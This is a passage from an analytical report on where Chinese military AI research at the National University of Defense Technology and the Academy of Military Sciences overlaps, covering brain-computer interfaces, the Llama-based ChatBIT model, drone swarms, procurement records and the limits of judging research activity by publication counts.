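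Yin later published on brain-computer interfaces from NIIDT and the Tianjin center. The research overlaps in this field at least partly because he changed employers and kept working on the same subject. His move also supports the idea that NIIDT drew some of its staff from NUDT, although one career is not evidence of how many others made the same move.

Spellers are mainly useful to people with paralysis. They are slow and the user has to concentrate on a screen, so they are a long way from letting a soldier control a drone by thought. The military is interested in combining human and machine judgment more generally, which the academy's laboratory at Tianjin University also studies.

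### ChatBIT and the work on language models

In 2024 the language model ChatBIT drew attention abroad because Chinese researchers had built it on Llama, which the American company Meta had made available for download. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, credited it to AMS researchers. A Reuters report in The Japan Times (2024) described six authors from three institutions, two of them under AMS.

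The journal's record of *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists four institutions. Three of the six authors, including the first, were at the Beijing Institute of Technology, whose initials probably explain the "BIT" in ChatBIT. One was at Minzu University of China, also in Beijing. The other two worked for AMS, one at its Military Science Information Research Center and one at NIIDT. The grant came from Beijing's municipal science foundation. ChatBIT is better described as a university project with AMS participants than as the academy's own model.

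Zhang and colleagues wanted to help with open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. Language models are risky for this purpose because they often invent facts. The team collected about 100,000 specialized dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune, or further train, the existing model LLaMA-13B. They then compared the result with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot built on the same model.

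ChatBIT scored about 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on all four measures, BLEU and three versions of ROUGE. These mainly count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so an answer can match most of the reference's words and still get the important fact wrong. ChatBIT was also trained on military dialogue, so it would be expected to sound more like the military reference answers than a general chatbot does. The scores are therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that ChatBIT is more accurate and reliable.

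Cheung gives two examples that are more relevant. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described its work correctly and Vicuna did not. ChatBIT also explained a technical term used in evaluating weapons more fully. Both examples come from the ChatBIT paper, whose authors had reason to choose favorable ones. According to Cheung, they argued that ChatBIT was ready for use in military question-answering and analysis, but he does not report that any unit adopted it. By late 2026, a model of this size and age is far behind those that anyone can download, so ChatBIT matters mainly as evidence of who was working with whom.

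The paper partly meets Wuthnow's test of co-authorship across AMS, since the information center and NIIDT are separate units. However, neither unit houses the academy's doctrine writers, so the paper is not evidence that theorists and engineers work together.

The link to NUDT is the journal, 国防科技 (*National Defense Technology*), which the university publishes. NUDT's editors had therefore read the paper, but publishing AMS work is not the same as doing research with AMS. Cheung also describes Llama-based research at two state arms companies and in the police, but attributes none to NUDT. The university built the Tianhe supercomputers and probably does language-model research too, which Cheung likely missed because he surveyed only projects that used Llama.

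The PLA wanted such tools. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for systems to follow world events through news and social media, translate foreign documents and write regular reports. ChatBIT was a small experiment in the same area.

| Field | NUDT | AMS | Evidence and date |
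|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and other unmanned vehicles | Swarm research, including formation flights | NIIDT's unmanned-systems center; Tianjin center | NUDT flight tests, about 2019; Allen, 2019; China Aerospace Studies Institute, 2025 |
| Machine vision | Target recognition in radar images | Ways of fooling vision systems, partly with NUDT | Published papers, 2020s |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Hu Dewen's group | Yin Erwei at NIIDT; joint laboratory at Tianjin University | Published papers, 2010s onward; Kania, 2020 |
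| Language models | Publisher of the ChatBIT paper; no model in Cheung's survey | Two of ChatBIT's six authors | Zhang and colleagues, 2024; Cheung, 2024 |

### What the PLA buys from others

Purchases can reveal work that researchers do not publish. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has collected thousands of Chinese military procurement notices. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024 to identify the PLA's suppliers.

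Neither NUDT nor AMS can be among the top fifteen suppliers, because McFaul and colleagues account for all eleven that were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties. The eleven were seven state arms companies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and three of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities that work closely with the military. One of the three was the Beijing Institute of Technology, where half of ChatBIT's authors worked.

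NUDT could still appear further down the list. Of the universities that won at least two contracts, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that tracks Chinese universities' military ties, rated 29 as "high" or "very high" risk. It classed 21 of them as civilian, and another seven were the Seven Sons. The remaining one could be NUDT or another military or security university.

Even a complete absence from the notices would not mean that the two bodies do little AI research. They are part of the PLA, which was the buyer in most of the notices and can assign work to its own researchers without a tender. The notices also exclude classified contracts. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of Chinese military spending.

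NUDT and AMS more likely appear in the records as buyers. Many contracts look like parts of another organization's research project. Beijing Jiao Tong University won one for software to analyze uncertainty in a machine-learning method, and Beijing University of Technology won one for prototype hardware to help swarms navigate. Research institutions received an average of about $161,000 per contract. A military laboratory might well buy such things from a university, but so might a unit that tests equipment, and McFaul and colleagues do not break down the buyers by institution.

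Probasco and colleagues found many requests for proposals with small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes and experiments. One sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, and others sought better communications within swarms. These requests are close to the swarm research at NUDT and AMS, but Probasco and colleagues do not identify the units behind them. They also withheld references to individual documents, which are no longer online. They left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies, so their findings are least complete in the field where NUDT and AMS overlap most.

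The contracts show that the overlap extends well beyond these two institutions. Harbin Engineering University, Tsinghua University and Beijing University of Technology all won contracts related to groups of machines that act together. If the PLA pays several universities for this work, it is less remarkable that two of its own institutions also do it.

### Why visible work is a poor measure

NUDT is much more visible than AMS. Its professors and students publish widely, and some appear at international events. The program of ICGNC (2026), a guidance, navigation and control conference that accepted 1,136 papers in English, lists six plenary speakers, including Hu Dewen of NUDT and one from the University of Cyprus.

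A university has reasons to publicize its research, because its doctoral students need publications, its professors need reputations, and it has to attract applicants. AMS also trains graduate students, but teaching is a much smaller part of its work. It could therefore have about as much research under way as NUDT and publish far less of it.

Paper counts can be a misleading measure of how much research an institution does. Suppose two institutions each run 100 projects, and each published project produces one paper. If one institution publishes half its projects and the other publishes a twentieth, outsiders will find 50 papers from the first and five from the second, so the first will look ten times as active. To estimate the real number of projects, they would have to divide each institution's paper count by the share of projects it publishes, and nobody outside knows that share for NUDT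 or AMS.

The same problem affects joint papers. If the two institutions had 20 joint projects and followed the stricter partner's rule of publishing one in 20, only one paper would appear, and an outsider might conclude that they hardly cooperate.

Secrecy also distorts which fields appear in the table. In a study of American research ties with China's official defense laboratories, the Institute for Security and Development Policy in Stockholm (ISDP 2026) notes that many other Chinese laboratories also do extensive defense research or run classified programs. Such a laboratory is more likely to publish work with civilian uses, such as spellers for paralyzed patients, than work close to military use. The table therefore shows the fields in which both bodies, or their partners, were willing to publish, which may not be the fields that matter most to either.

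### Three possible explanations

The overlap could be duplication, deliberate competition, or a division of labor in which the two bodies handle different stages of the same work. Analysts who study the two institutions have not settled on any of these explanations.

If the overlap is duplication, the two bodies should be working on the same problems with similar methods, rarely publishing together and buying similar equipment separately. Duplication could have arisen without a plan, since the 2017 reforms left both bodies working on technology and some engineers probably brought their old subjects to AMS. Yin's career fits this account well, but the joint papers on machine vision are evidence against it, at least in that field. Duplication can also be useful because two teams may find different answers, so the PLA's leaders may know about it and let it continue.

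Competition would require somebody to set both institutions the same task, compare the results and reward the better one. The CMC's Science and Technology Commission, which funds military research, could have done this. McFaul and colleagues report that Beijing wants more competition among defense suppliers, and that private companies and research institutions won 61 percent of the AI contracts they were known to have bid on, compared with 63 percent for state-owned companies. The true rates are probably lower because the notices list only the three strongest bids. This evidence concerns organizations that sell to the military, and McFaul and colleagues do not extend it to the PLA's own research bodies. Competition is the weakest of the three explanations because there is no known case of the CMC making NUDT and AMS compete.

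If NUDT and AMS divide their research by stages, they do so only loosely. Under such a division, NUDT would develop general methods and train the people, while AMS would adapt the results to military needs and test them. New subjects should then appear first at NUDT and later at AMS, with staff or joint papers connecting the two. Brain-computer interfaces followed this order, and AMS's recent recruitment for work on testing AI also fits. But Allen found that NIIDT's AI center did basic research, and NUDT has gone well beyond theory by flying its own swarms.

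Yin's move could reflect either duplication or a division by stages, because a researcher can carry a project forward or start a second version of it elsewhere. It would suggest duplication if Hu's group in Changsha kept working on the same problems as Yin, and a division by stages if the group moved on to new methods that NIIDT later took up.
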